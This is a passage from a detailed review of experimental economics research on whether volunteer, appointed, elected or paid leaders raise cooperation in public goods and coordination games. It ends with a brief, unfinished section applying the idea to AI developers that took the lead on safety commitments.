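Followers may feel grateful to someone who volunteered for a costly role. Eisenkopf and Kölpin leave this out of their model, in which followers care about how much each person earns but not about how the leader got the role. They considered more complex models of reciprocity and concluded that these would not change their main predictions. But they were studying appointed leaders, so their conclusion is little evidence of whether followers are more grateful to volunteers.

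Appointed leaders also choose how much to give. A leader picked by the computer could give nothing, so a gift of 15 tokens is generous whether the leader volunteered or was appointed. A volunteer has also chosen a role that usually earns less than following, but this may add only a little to the followers' gratitude.

The best evidence that choosing to lead matters comes from the investment game of Kleine, Königstein and Rozsnyói, in which volunteers with equal endowments received more in return than imposed leaders who had sent the same amount. Only one player in each pair chose the order, so the followers had not chosen their role. They also decided last, so they had nothing to gain in that round from learning the leader's type. Gratitude is therefore a plausible explanation, but the result rests on only 16 volunteers and hardly appeared among rich players.

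Followers can also reward a leader much more easily in that game. Each point a follower sends back gives the leader 3 points and benefits nobody else. In a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.4, a follower has to give 2.5 tokens to raise the leader's earnings by one. Everyone else in the group gains as much as the leader does, including members who gave nothing. Followers could therefore feel grateful to volunteers without this having much effect on contributions.

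Followers may also blame a volunteer more than an appointed leader for setting a bad example. In the duopoly experiments described earlier, followers were more likely to punish an exploitative leader when the order of moves resulted from the players' own choices. If this applies to public goods games, followers will give more after a generous volunteer and less after a stingy one than after an appointed leader, so their contributions will track the volunteer's more closely. The correlations in Lyon showed the opposite, although the selection effect among followers may have hidden such a response.

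### Do people cooperate more when they have a say?

Rivas and Sutter suggest that people cooperate more when they can influence the rules of their interaction. They cite experiments in which groups contributed more after choosing whether to allow rewards or punishments. But people who choose such rules may be more cooperative to begin with, and the same problem arises when comparing volunteers with appointed leaders.

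Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of voting from differences between the voters. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, whose members played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Each player earned more by defecting whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated (50 points each) than if both defected (40 each). If only one player defected, that player earned 60 and the other 10.

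Each group then voted on a fine that would reduce the lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48. With the fine, cooperating pays slightly more than defecting if the partner also cooperates. But cooperating is so costly when the partner defects that it is worthwhile only for a player who is more than about 94% sure the partner will cooperate. The fine therefore works well only if players expect others to respond to it.

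After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If it ignored the vote, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted, but not how many people had voted for the fine. The table shows how many players cooperated in the next round when the fine applied.

| Player's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
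|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The overall difference of 22 percentage points in cooperation is partly a selection effect. Supporters of the fine made up 76% of players in groups that chose it, but 52% in groups where the computer imposed it. Comparing people who voted the same way removes this effect. Supporters cooperated much more when their group had chosen the fine, while opponents initially behaved the same whether it was chosen or imposed.

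Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 points of this difference to selection, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. They also compared groups in which the vote was tied, so only chance determined the outcome. Over the ten remaining rounds, members cooperated 52% of the time when the vote decided in favour of the fine and 44% when the computer imposed it. But this comparison had only six groups of one kind and five of the other, and the difference was not significant in most of their tests.

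Players also learn from a successful vote that others support the fine, which could make them more optimistic. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran ten more sessions in which everyone learned whether at least two or at most two members had voted for it. When the computer imposed the fine, 62.5% of the supporters who knew that at least two members wanted it cooperated, well below the 82% in groups that had chosen the fine. Information about other people's votes seems to account for only about a fifth of the original gap among supporters.

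A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, removes the selection effect differently, by weighting each kind of voter by their share of all participants, not just those in groups that chose the policy. With these weights, the results in the table give cooperation rates of about 63% for a chosen fine and 50% for an imposed one, so the advantage of choosing is about 13 points instead of 22. But the effect did not appear in another of the paper's experiments, in which people worked on a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Having a say may matter mainly when people need to trust one another to cooperate, as they do in public goods games.

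Volunteering gives followers less of a say than voting does. They can volunteer to lead, but they do not choose who leads them, and most do not volunteer. In Lyon, players who rarely volunteered gave 3.0 tokens as followers whether or not they had been able to volunteer. If having a say makes people more cooperative, it had no visible effect on these players, even though their volunteer leaders also gave more. Rivas and Sutter's volunteer groups may have felt more ownership of the arrangement, since they used it together for 16 rounds, but the experiment cannot separate this from the other differences between the groups.

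### Do volunteers simply give more?

The simplest explanation is that volunteers are more generous and followers respond to the amount given. The results in Lyon support this fairly well. Players who often volunteered gave 13.2 tokens when the computer appointed them and 12.4 when they volunteered. The difference was largest among players who rarely volunteered, who gave only 7.0 tokens when appointed. A group might therefore get most of the benefit of volunteers by appointing people who have often volunteered before, even if they did not volunteer this time.

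This explanation may not account for all of Rivas and Sutter's results. They found that the gap between leaders' and followers' contributions was about the same with volunteers as with imposed leaders. But followers usually add less than one token for each extra token the leader gives, so the gap should have been wider with volunteers if their larger contributions were the only difference.

Volunteers in Jena gave about 6 tokens more than imposed leaders, and their followers gave about 7 tokens more than followers of imposed leaders. Even if each follower added 0.7 tokens for every extra token from the leader, the volunteers' larger gifts would explain only about 4 of those 7 tokens. If each follower added 0.3 tokens, as the Lyon results imply, the larger gifts would explain about 2.

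The remaining 3 to 5 tokens could reflect gratitude towards volunteers, the effect of having a say, better-timed leadership or chance. Successful cooperation in one round could also have encouraged larger gifts in the next.

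## What happens when nobody volunteers, or several people do?

Volunteers tend to give more than appointed leaders, but a group that relies on volunteers may end up without a leader. In Lyon, members of leaderless groups gave 1.84 of their 20 tokens on average under the basic rules, while members of groups with a volunteer gave about 7.7. In Montpellier, Préget and colleagues found averages of 1.36 tokens without a leader and about 8.6 with one.

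The Lyon figure is more reliable because over 40% of the groups there had no leader. The Montpellier figure comes from just nine rounds. Two of the ten groups account for seven of these, and all but one came in round 14 or later, when contributions were falling anyway. In those groups, poor cooperation may have discouraged people from volunteering, and the lack of a volunteer may also have reduced cooperation.

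Players in Lyon changed groups every period, so no group had a bad history of its own. Leaderless groups still gave less as the game went on, from 3.8 tokens per member in the first ten periods to 1.2 in the next ten and 0.9 in the last ten. In each ten-period block, followers of a volunteer gave about 3 tokens more than members of leaderless groups.

### Why silence is bad news

When anyone in a group could give first but nobody does, members learn that everybody chose not to. Préget and colleagues call this a "very bad signal" that ruins cooperation. Members learn nothing about one another from giving at once if the rules don't allow anyone to go first.

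Suppose half of all players are cooperative, and that cooperative players volunteer 40% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Overall, players volunteer 25% of the time, as in Lyon. By Bayes' rule, a player who stays silent has a 0.30 / 0.75 = 40% chance of being cooperative, down from 50%. If cooperative players volunteered 80% of the time instead, silence would reduce the chance to 18%. So silence is stronger evidence that a player is uncooperative under a rule that usually produces a leader, such as the clock rule in Montpellier.

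A fall from 50% to 40% is too small to explain the collapse in Lyon on its own. But conditional cooperators also know the others saw that nobody volunteered and will probably give less as a result, so they have reason to cut their own gifts further. They also have no generous first gift to reassure them.

Part of the collapse is a selection effect, since a leaderless group contains only people who did not volunteer, and they tend to give less anyway. In Lyon, however, players who had not volunteered gave about 4.4 tokens when somebody else led and only 1.8 when nobody did. Even players who volunteered in more than 35% of periods gave just 3.1 tokens when nobody in their group volunteered, compared with 8.0 when they followed a volunteer.

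### Counting the groups without a leader

Arbak and Villeval describe groups with volunteer leaders as more efficient than groups with appointed ones, but they do not report an average that includes the groups where nobody volunteered. The estimate below is this report's rough calculation from their average gifts.

A volunteer gave about 12.0 tokens and the two followers 5.5 each, so a group with a volunteer gave about 23.0 tokens in total. A leaderless group gave about 5.5. Since 57% of groups had a leader, the average group gave

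0.57 × 23.0 + 0.43 × 5.5 = 15.5 tokens

A group with an appointed leader gave 19.7 tokens (9.65 + 2 × 5.03). Appointing a leader raised the average group's total by about 4 tokens, even though appointed leaders gave less than volunteers.

One problem with this estimate is that the figure of 12.0 includes offers from candidates who lost the draw and never led. Earnings provide a check because they depend only on what players actually gave. The average earnings that Arbak and Villeval report imply that players gave totals of about 22.1 tokens with a volunteer, 4.7 with no leader and 18.9 with an appointed leader. The average under the volunteer rule is then 14.6, again about 4 tokens lower than with appointed leaders.

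Appointed leaders served only in periods 11 to 20, after contributions had fallen, and correcting for this makes the volunteer rule look worse. In the sessions where players could volunteer under the basic rules in periods 11 to 20, groups gave 21.3 tokens with a volunteer and 3.6 without. About 23% of players volunteered in those periods, which should give roughly 55% of groups a leader and a group average of about 13.3 tokens. The comparison uses 36 players in one set of sessions and 51 in another, so differences between the players could explain some of the gap.

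The figures for the whole game imply that the volunteer rule would match appointment only if about 81% of groups had a leader. To reach that share in groups of three, each player would have to volunteer about 43% of the time instead of 25%. Rivas and Sutter's groups in Jena had a leader in nearly every round, well above that share, so leaderless rounds hardly affected their averages.

A group could also let people volunteer and appoint someone only if nobody does. Players who rarely volunteered gave 7.0 tokens when the computer appointed them and 3.0 when they followed an appointed leader. A group of only such players would give about 13 tokens, compared with 5.5 for a leaderless group. The average over all groups would then be about 18.7 tokens, close to the 19.7 with appointed leaders. None of the experiments described here tested this rule, though, and people might volunteer less if they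 knew that somebody would have to lead anyway.

### Four selection rules in Beijing

*How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* allows a more direct comparison because Xu, Zhang and Zheng tested appointed leaders and a control condition alongside their three rules for volunteering. Each of the five conditions had 32 students, who played ten periods online, with 20 tokens and a new group in each period.

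| Rule | Average gift, all groups | Groups with a leader | Average gift with a leader | Average gift without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: nobody can lead | 6.1 | None | – | 6.1 |
| Computer appoints a leader | 7.8 | 100% | 7.8 | – |
| Every volunteer leads | 2.7 | 56% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Computer draws one volunteer | 6.0 | 75% | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Computer asks one member, who may decline | 7.3 | 49% | 11.0 | 3.8 |

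Contributions were lowest when every volunteer led, at 3.3 tokens below the control. The other three rules did not differ significantly from the control, although contributions were somewhat higher when the computer appointed a leader or asked one member to lead. Across the three rules that relied on volunteers, 40% of groups had no leader.

Xu and colleagues predicted that asking one member to lead would work best and letting every volunteer lead would work worst. They expected willing leaders to give more than appointed ones, several leaders to free ride on one another, and members to lose heart if everyone had refused to lead. Letting every volunteer lead did work worst. Asking one member worked best among the rules for volunteering, but no better than appointing a leader.

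Comparing leaderless groups with the control helps separate the effect of learning that nobody volunteered from the effect of having no example to follow. All four members give at the same time in both, but members of leaderless groups gave only 1.7 tokens each under the random draw, compared with 6.1 in the control. Yu and Kocher's groups in Munich also gave less when nobody volunteered than when volunteering was not possible.

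Selection probably explains less than half of the drop in Beijing. About a quarter of players volunteered under the random draw, and those who lost the draw gave 11.1 tokens as followers. If a quarter of the players in the control would also have volunteered, and they gave 11.1 tokens too, the other control players must have given about 4.3 on average. Members of leaderless groups gave 2.6 tokens less than those other players. This estimate assumes that the students in the two conditions were equally cooperative.

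Xu and colleagues treat the 80 groups formed under each rule as independent, but that assumption is uncertain because each condition had only two sessions of 16 students. Every player was grouped with three of the other 15 people in each period, so a few stingy players could soon affect a whole session. If each session counts as one observation, a standard rank test comparing two sessions with two others cannot give a two-sided p-value below one third, however large the difference. The gap between the control and the worst rule is large, but some of it could reflect who happened to be in those sessions.

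Across a whole session, keeping groups fixed produces more independent observations than changing them, since 16 students in fixed groups form four groups that never affect one another. Xu and colleagues argue that changing the groups produces more.

### Why several leaders may give less than one

When several people volunteer to lead, each additional leader sets another example but leaves one fewer follower to influence and makes any single leader's gift less important.

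Suppose each follower gives 0.6 tokens more when the leaders' average gift rises by one token. In a group of four where each token given returns 0.4 to every member, if a lone leader gives an extra token, the three followers give 1.8 more in total. The leader gets back 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12 tokens, which is more than the extra token given. With two leaders, an extra token from one of them raises the average by only half a token, so the two followers add 0.3 each and that leader gets back 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. With three leaders, a leader who gives an extra token gets back only 0.48.

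If there are two leaders and both give an extra token, however, each follower adds 0.6 and each leader gets back 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28. The leaders therefore face their own public goods problem. Both gain if both give more, but each gains even more if only the other does.

If followers copy the lowest of the leaders' gifts instead of the average, the more generous of two leaders cannot raise the followers' gifts by giving more. That leader therefore gets back only 0.4 tokens from each extra token given.

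At first sight, the Beijing results fit this account. When every volunteer led, leaders learned how many of them there were before choosing their gifts. They gave 8.2 tokens on average, compared with 12.7 for leaders drawn at random from the candidates. Half of them gave 5 tokens or fewer, compared with 28% of randomly drawn leaders, 31% of appointed leaders, and 8% of leaders when one member could accept or decline the role.

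Free riding among leaders cannot be the whole explanation, because most of these leaders led alone. Players led 56 times in 45 groups, so at most 11 groups had more than one leader, and at most 22 leaders shared the role. Yet 28 leaders gave 5 tokens or fewer, so at least six of them gave that little knowing that nobody else was leading. If the lone leaders had averaged 12.7 tokens, those who shared the role would have had to average only slightly more than one token, so lone volunteers under this rule were probably less generous too, perhaps because of who was in the two sessions.

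Xu and colleagues also report that followers' giving correlated more strongly with that of the least generous leader (0.42) than with that of the most generous one (0.28). Their p-values imply that these figures cover 44 groups. In most of those groups, the most and least generous leaders were the same person, so the difference between the correlations comes from 11 groups at most. This is weak evidence that followers take the lowest gift as permission to give little, though it would make sense for them to do so.

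Some evidence from other experiments suggests that having more first movers does not help. In some of the groups studied by Rivas and Sutter and by Haigner and Wakolbinger, one member gave last, and Eichenseer points out that such a group can be seen as having three leaders and one follower. This arrangement did not raise contributions, but the three early givers had not volunteered.

Players also volunteered less often when every volunteer had to lead than when the computer drew one of them. Xu and colleagues think they were hoping that others would lead. But volunteering was a smaller commitment under the draw, because volunteers were chosen only 73% of the time. Players led about equally often under the two rules, in 17.5% and 19% of cases. They may have been willing to lead about that often, and volunteered more when they might not be chosen.

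### Asking one person

When the computer asked one member and that person agreed, the leader gave 16.2 tokens on average and followers gave 9.3, both the highest averages in the experiment. Someone who agrees under this rule cannot be counting on another volunteer to share the cost.

A refusal also did less damage than silence from all four members. Leaderless groups gave 3.8 tokens per member under this rule, so even if the person who refused gave nothing, the other three gave at most 5.1 on average. That is about a token below the control. The difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether one refusal discourages the others.

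Too many people said no for the rule to match appointed leaders. With these averages, at least 56% of those asked would have to agree, but only 49% did.

He and Zheng (2024) obtained a better result for this rule in *Promoting cooperation by leading*, which studies groups that stay together. Xu and colleagues report that, in that experiment, asking one member worked better than either appointing a leader or drawing one from the volunteers. The lasting effect of a generous gift in a fixed group may explain the difference, but there were so few sessions in Beijing that the two results may not conflict.

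People seem much less willing to accept the role of leader if they have to lead for the whole game. In *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments* (Dannenberg, 2015), one randomly selected member chose between giving first, making a non-binding pledge before everyone gave at once, and not leading. Few chose to give first, and pledges raised contributions only slightly. Pledges are not always this weak, since Eichenseer cites an experiment by Pogrebna and colleagues in which non-binding announcements worked as well as binding commitments.

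Dannenberg found two reasons why those who gave first gave more. People raised their contributions when the rules made them lead by example, and those who chose to lead that way were particularly cooperative. Appointing a leader raises the leader's contribution in every group. Relying on volunteers also brings in more cooperative leaders, but only in the few groups where the selected member agrees to go first.

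Eichenseer reports that Dannenberg's groups gave more under voluntary leaders than under imposed ones. But Xu and colleagues explain that Dannenberg sorted the groups by whether the selected member chose to lead. The comparison therefore leaves out groups whose selected member declined, and including them would lower the average for voluntary leadership as a rule.

A long commitment also makes each refusal more harmful. In the Beijing experiment, a group whose selected member declined had no leader for one period, and the computer then formed new groups and selected someone else. In Dannenberg's experiment, the group had no leader for the rest of the game. A member who accepted could not step down if the others gave little in return, which may be why so few accepted.

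## When do followers accept a leader's right to lead?

A group with a leader may still doubt that this person is entitled to set the standard for everyone else. Followers' acceptance could depend on whether the leader got the role by chance, by the group's choice or by volunteering. Social scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) uses the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition, in which people regard a legitimate authority as "appropriate, proper and just".

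Legitimacy is different from influence, which is how much followers' behaviour changes with the leader's. In the informed-donor game described earlier, followers copied the first player because they inferred from the gift that the return was probably good. They would have had the same reason to copy someone whose right to go first they disputed. A follower may also fully accept a leader's right to set the standard but give nothing, because giving is expensive.

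Experimenters measure a leader's influence by comparing how followers respond to large and small contributions from the leader. To detect legitimacy, they have to hold the leader's behaviour constant and vary how the leader got the role. Suppose a leader contributes 10 tokens, and each follower contributes 6 if the leader was chosen by lottery but 8 if the group chose the leader. The extra 2 tokens are evidence that being chosen by the group gave the leader more legitimacy.

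Other signs that followers see a leader as legitimate are voting to keep an arrangement, as in Rivas and Sutter's volunteer groups, and being willing to go along with a decision they opposed. Punishing or expelling a leader would suggest the opposite. All of these signs are indirect, since people can vote for an arrangement or comply with a decision simply because they benefit from it.

### Do people listen more to a leader they elected?

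Brandts and colleagues studied 295 students at Florida State University in 59 groups of five. Each group acted as a firm whose output depended on its least hard-working member. In every round, each member chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

payoff = 200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the group

The bonus, B, was 6 for the first six rounds. If everyone chooses an effort of 40, each member earns 240, compared with 200 if everyone chooses 0. But a member who raises effort from 0 to 10 loses 50 if anyone else stays at 0, and gains only 10 if all the others do the same. By the sixth round, the lowest effort was 0 in 55 of the 59 groups.

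Forty of the groups then got a leader for the remaining 12 rounds. The leader typed a message to the group before each round, and then everyone chose at once, whereas leaders in public goods games choose first. Members saw only the lowest effort in the group, so a leader could not set a visible example. The computer picked the leader at random in 20 groups. In the other 20, members voted after seeing one another's trivia quiz scores and average effort so far. The experimenters also raised the bonus to 10 in half of the groups with random leaders and half of those with elected leaders.

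The table shows the average of the groups' lowest efforts over the last six rounds.

| | Bonus stays at 6 | Bonus rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0 | 5.2 |
| Random leader | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected leader | 25.5 | 38.7 |

Having a leader mattered much more than how the group got one. Electing the leader added about 7 units of effort. This difference is only weakly significant in the main analysis, but it becomes clearer when Brandts and colleagues control for the leader's characteristics.

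Elected leaders had answered 2.0 quiz questions correctly on average, compared with 1.1 for other members of their groups, and had worked harder in the early rounds. But neither characteristic made a leader more effective. Elected leaders also sent more useful messages, especially in the first three rounds. They more often told the group to choose 40 and explained why. Once Brandts and colleagues accounted for the leader's first message, the advantage of elected leaders disappeared.

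Followers responded about equally to the same suggestion whether or not the leader had won a vote. Brandts and colleagues therefore suggest that legitimacy mainly affected the leaders, who felt more responsible for the group after being elected. But followers may still have cared about legitimacy. The estimated difference in their response is close to zero, but so imprecise that the true difference could be almost as large as the effect of the suggestion itself.

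The elections may also have given leaders little standing. Thirteen of the 20 winners received only two of the five votes, and members could vote for themselves, so some winners may have had the support of just one other person. Followers learned who had won but not by how much.

Brandts and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011), that offers some evidence that followers respond to an election. Members of four-person groups wrote short statements about how to play a public goods game and then voted for a leader, who suggested a contribution in each round. Elected leaders suggested about the same amounts as randomly chosen ones, but their groups contributed more and followed the suggestions slightly more closely. The winning statements tended to set out sensible ways to cooperate, though, so followers may have been responding to a good plan.

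People can also choose a leader for one reason and follow for another. In the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, where leaders divided the group's earnings, members chose leaders who had written explicitly about fairness and efficiency. Leaders who promised fairness were more likely to be fair. But when followers decided how much to contribute, they paid more attention to the leader's first contribution than to what the leader had written.

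### Do people accept an elected leader's decisions?

Schories (2022), in *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, varied how leaders were chosen while keeping their power the same. In Hamburg, 280 people played in groups of four. They played the same prisoner's dilemma as in the voting experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, but a leader made the group's decision about the fine. Half the groups elected their leader and half got one by lottery. The leader made no other decision for the group and then played on as an ordinary member.

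As in that experiment, the computer sometimes ignored the leader's decision and chose at random whether to impose the fine. Members always learned what the leader had wanted and whether the leader or the computer had made the final decision. The table shows how many people cooperated in the next round.

| Leader chosen by | Leader imposed the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Leader rejected the fine | Computer rejected the fine |
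|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 85% | 69% | 25% | 56% |
| Lottery | 80% | 80% | 33% | 68% |

Schories combines these figures into a "democracy premium", the effect of the leader's decision on cooperation after removing the effects of the fine itself and of differences in what members wanted. The premium was 47 percentage points for elected leaders and 19 points for lottery leaders, but only the elected leaders' premium was statistically significant. Both kinds of leader had the same power, so Schories concludes that people respond to legitimacy and not just to authority.

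The difference between the two premiums is much less certain. The estimates are 28 points apart, but given their standard errors, the true difference could plausibly range from 24 points in favour of lottery leaders to about 80 in favour of elected ones. Only one of the premiums is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two differ.

Much of the premium also comes from low cooperation after a leader rejected the fine. In a simpler analysis that adjusts for members' preferences, cooperation was 14 points higher when an elected leader imposed the fine than when the computer did, and 30 points lower when an elected leader rejected it. The rejection took effect for only six elected leaders and three lottery leaders.

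Part of the premium may have another explanation. When a leader's decision took effect, members knew that the leader wanted the game they were about to play, but when the computer decided, the leader might have wanted the other one. Members may have taken the leader's preference as a clue to how the leader would behave, whether or not they thought the leader had a right to decide. This applies to both elected and lottery leaders, so it does not explain why their premiums might differ.

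Members who had privately opposed the fine provide a stricter test, because accepting a decision one disagrees with is closer to what legitimacy means. Under elected leaders, 9 of 14 such members (64%) cooperated when the leader imposed the fine, and 4 of 10 (40%) did when the computer imposed it. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Before the election, the elected leaders had cooperated less than other members, in an average of 2.5 of the ten rounds compared with 3.5, even though 43% of voters said they had picked someone who seemed cooperative. Afterwards, they cooperated about as often as lottery leaders. Whether their own candidate had won also made no significant difference to members. If elections did raise cooperation here, the effect probably came more from the procedure than from the person elected.

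The two experiments therefore point to different explanations. In Florida, elected leaders had 12 rounds to work harder for their groups, and they did. In Hamburg, leaders made only one decision, so any advantage of electing them had to come from how the others reacted.

### Village presidents and their neighbours

Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied leaders who already held office. They worked with 580 people in 52 rural communities in Bolivia. Each community elects a president by majority vote at a public meeting. The job is unpaid, and local accounts suggest that presidents do not seek it and find it a burden.

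Participants earned 35 bolivianos, about $5, for filling in a survey. They could then give any part of it towards environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos per book. In some sessions everyone gave privately. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen member gave publicly first, and the rest then gave privately.

| Who gave first | Leader's gift | Followers' average gift | Average for everyone |
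|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 7.8 |
| Random member | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| President | 14.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

Jack and Recalde estimate that having the president go first raised a session's total contributions by about 20%, while having a random member go first made little difference. But judging by the averages in the table, about 95% of the increase came from the president's own contribution. Followers of presidents gave the same on average as people in sessions where nobody went first.

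The president's example changed how many people gave at least 10 bolivianos, the price of a book. Compared with people in sessions without a leader, followers were about 15 percentage points more likely to give this much if the president had done so, and 18 points less likely if the president had given less. When a randomly chosen member led, followers were 12 points more likely to give this much if the leader had, and 9 points less likely if the leader had not. Presidents look somewhat more influential than random members, but the difference is not statistically significant.

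Some of this influence probably came from people taking the president's gift as information about whether the books were worth buying, rather than from a right to lead. Jack and Recalde let half of the participants inspect the books before anyone gave, and the other half responded more strongly to the president's gift.

Leaders' personal characteristics also mattered. Presidents tended to be wealthier and better educated than their neighbours, and differed in, for example, how often they attended meetings. Randomly chosen leaders with a similar profile were just as influential as presidents. Holding office seemed to matter mainly for leaders without this profile.

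As in Florida, the position seems to have changed how leaders behaved. Presidents who gave privately gave no more than other people, although Jack and Recalde observed only eight of them. Presidents may have given more in public because they felt responsible for the community, or because they wanted to protect their reputation among people they would see again the next day.

### When a team's leader selects himself or herself

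The leaders in the three experiments above had not volunteered. In *Does appointing team leaders and shaping leadership styles increase effort?*, Chemin (2021) compared self-selected leaders with appointed ones in a field experiment where teams had to share knowledge and come up with ideas. Appointing able and hard-working leaders increased effort, knowledge-sharing and team performance. Giving leaders detailed instructions on how to coordinate the team, based on how free riders had behaved in earlier teams, had an even larger effect.

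Chemin's study compares appointed and self-appointed leaders directly, but it does not isolate the effect of how a leader gets the role, because the appointed leaders had qualities that would help any team. Their teams may have worked harder because the leaders were good at the job, or because the appointment persuaded members that the leaders deserved the role. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need equally able leaders in both sets of teams.

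The result is still a useful contrast with the public goods experiments, where most appointed leaders were picked by lot. An outsider who knows who would do the job well may be able to choose a better leader than a volunteer would be. But a team can doubt a leader's right to the job and still perform well, so better performance is not evidence of greater legitimacy.

### Does being paid undermine a volunteer's standing?

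Followers may be less willing to accept the standard a volunteer sets if the volunteer profits from leading. In the experiment by Cappelen, Reme and colleagues, high pay for leaders did harm, partly because of the people it attracted. High pay can increase the number of volunteers while making volunteering a weaker sign of a person's character.

Suppose half of all players are cooperative. Without pay, 40% of cooperative players and 10% of the rest volunteer. A small payment raises these shares to 70% and 20%, and a large one raises both to 80%. The table shows the results for groups of four.

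| Payment | Groups with at least one volunteer | Chance that a volunteer is cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 80% |
| Small | 91% | 78% |
| Large | Almost 100% | 50% |

In this invented example, the small payment produces many more leaders of almost the same quality. The large payment gives few additional groups a leader, and volunteers are then no more likely to be cooperative than anyone else.

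A payment also offsets what a gift costs the leader, which may be why high pay made it harder to lead by example in that experiment. With a marginal return of 0.4, a leader who gives 10 tokens gets 4 back and loses 6 unless the others respond. A payment of 6 tokens covers this loss, while a payment of 15 leaves the leader 9 tokens ahead. Followers see the same 10-token gift either way, but a well-paid leader has made no sacrifice for them to reciprocate.

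Followers may give less under a well-paid leader because they dislike earning less than someone else, even if they accept the leader's right to lead. In the volunteer experiments described earlier, unpaid leaders earned about 6 or 7 tokens less than their followers. A payment of that size would make earnings roughly equal, but a much larger one would put the leader well ahead. Followers who care about equality would then have a reason to give less, whatever they thought of the leader's motives.

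### Do people resent members who give more?

A volunteer who gives generously may provoke hostility even without profiting from the role. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods experiment with 16 sets of participants around the world. Members of each group contributed at the same time, saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some places, people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished high contributors about as much as low ones. In some of the latter, this was enough to cancel the benefit that punishment usually has for cooperation. People punished high contributors more often in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

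Parks and Stone (2010) found a similar reaction in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group*. Participants wanted to expel a member who gave a lot to a shared resource but used little of it. Two follow-up studies ruled out the explanation that this person seemed confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some of the participants who wanted to expel the generous member thought the member was setting an undesirable standard, and others thought the member was breaking the rules.

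People may resent generous members for raising the standard that everyone else has to meet. Parks and Stone's fourth study supports this explanation for some participants, but others objected to rule-breaking instead. Those participants might not object to a leader who gives generously in a game whose rules invite someone to lead.

The punishment of high contributors is harder to interpret. Low contributors may resent the high standard, or they may be hitting back because they suspect that the high contributors punished them in an earlier round. The two motives would look the same. The punishment cannot be a response to high contributors earning more, because in a linear public goods game someone who gives 20 tokens earns 15 less than someone who gives 5, whatever the others do.

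On average, followers give more when a leader gives more, which suggests that most do not resent high standards, though a minority may. The Bolivian results may show a limit to this. When a random member went first, followers became more likely to give at least 10 bolivianos as the leader's gift rose to 10, but not as it rose further. When a president went first, the likelihood kept rising. Villagers may have accepted a higher standard from a president than from a neighbour. But the estimates are imprecise, and people may have seen no need to give more than the price of a book.

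Neither study of hostility tested volunteer leaders. The high contributors in the punishment experiment gave at the same time as everyone else, and the generous member in Parks and Stone's studies had not offered to lead. A volunteer gives before the others choose, which puts more pressure on them and could cause more resentment. But followers may also be grateful to a volunteer for taking on a costly job they did not want.

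The volunteer experiments described earlier cannot settle this either, because their followers generally had no way to punish or expel the leader. They could show resentment only by giving less, which also hurts the other followers and looks the same as free riding. A better test would let followers pay to reduce the leader's earnings, and compare how they treat volunteers and leaders chosen by lottery when both gave the same amount.

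### Volunteers have faced lottery leaders but not elected ones

Experimenters have directly compared leaders who volunteered with leaders chosen at random several times, including in Lyon and in the investment game. They measured the leaders' influence but did not ask followers whether they thought the leader was entitled to go first.

None of the experiments described here compares volunteers with elected leaders. Comparing each with leaders chosen by lottery doesn't show which of the two followers accept more readily, because the leaders had different jobs. The elected leaders in Florida sent messages and those in Hamburg decided on a fine, while volunteers in public goods games give their own money first. An election might add much more to the standing of someone who makes decisions for others than to that of someone who only sets an example.

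The elections also differed from most elections outside the laboratory because nobody in Florida or Hamburg could run for the role or refuse it. An experimenter could ask who is willing to lead in a public goods game, then let some groups elect a leader from their volunteers and draw the leader by lot in the others. Every leader would then be a volunteer, but only the elected ones would have their group's consent.

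## How have rivals responded to AI developers that took the lead on safety?

An AI developer that commits itself to safety measures before its rivals do is a volunteer leader, because nobody appointed it. Its rivals can copy it, ignore it or take advantage of it. The most visible volunteers since 2023 have been Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is led by Dario Amodei, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman. Their rivals include Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

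Nobody assigned these leaders at random, and there is no control group. The companies also address their statements to customers, investors, recruits and legislators, not just to one another, so a rival's praise may have little to do with what it thinks of the leader.

### What would acceptance look like?

When a rival copies a company's safety policy, this shows that the company has influence but not that it has legitimacy, because the rival may not think the company is entitled to set the standard. A rival that publishes a similar policy three months later may be worried about losing staff, or a government may have asked both companies for a policy.

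A rival is more likely to have accepted another developer's lead on safety if it adopts the leader's safety measure and credits the source, joins a common commitment based on that measure, or defends the leader against an attack. A rival can show that it rejects the lead by accusing the leader of self-interest, refusing the measure, or speeding up while the leader holds back.

None of these signs is conclusive. A company loses nothing by giving the leader credit, and it may join a common commitment to please the government hosting the ceremony. It may also refuse a measure only because it is expensive. Defending a leader against someone powerful is probably the most informative sign, because a company that doubted the leader would have little reason to take the risk.

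### Anthropic's scaling policy and the frameworks that followed

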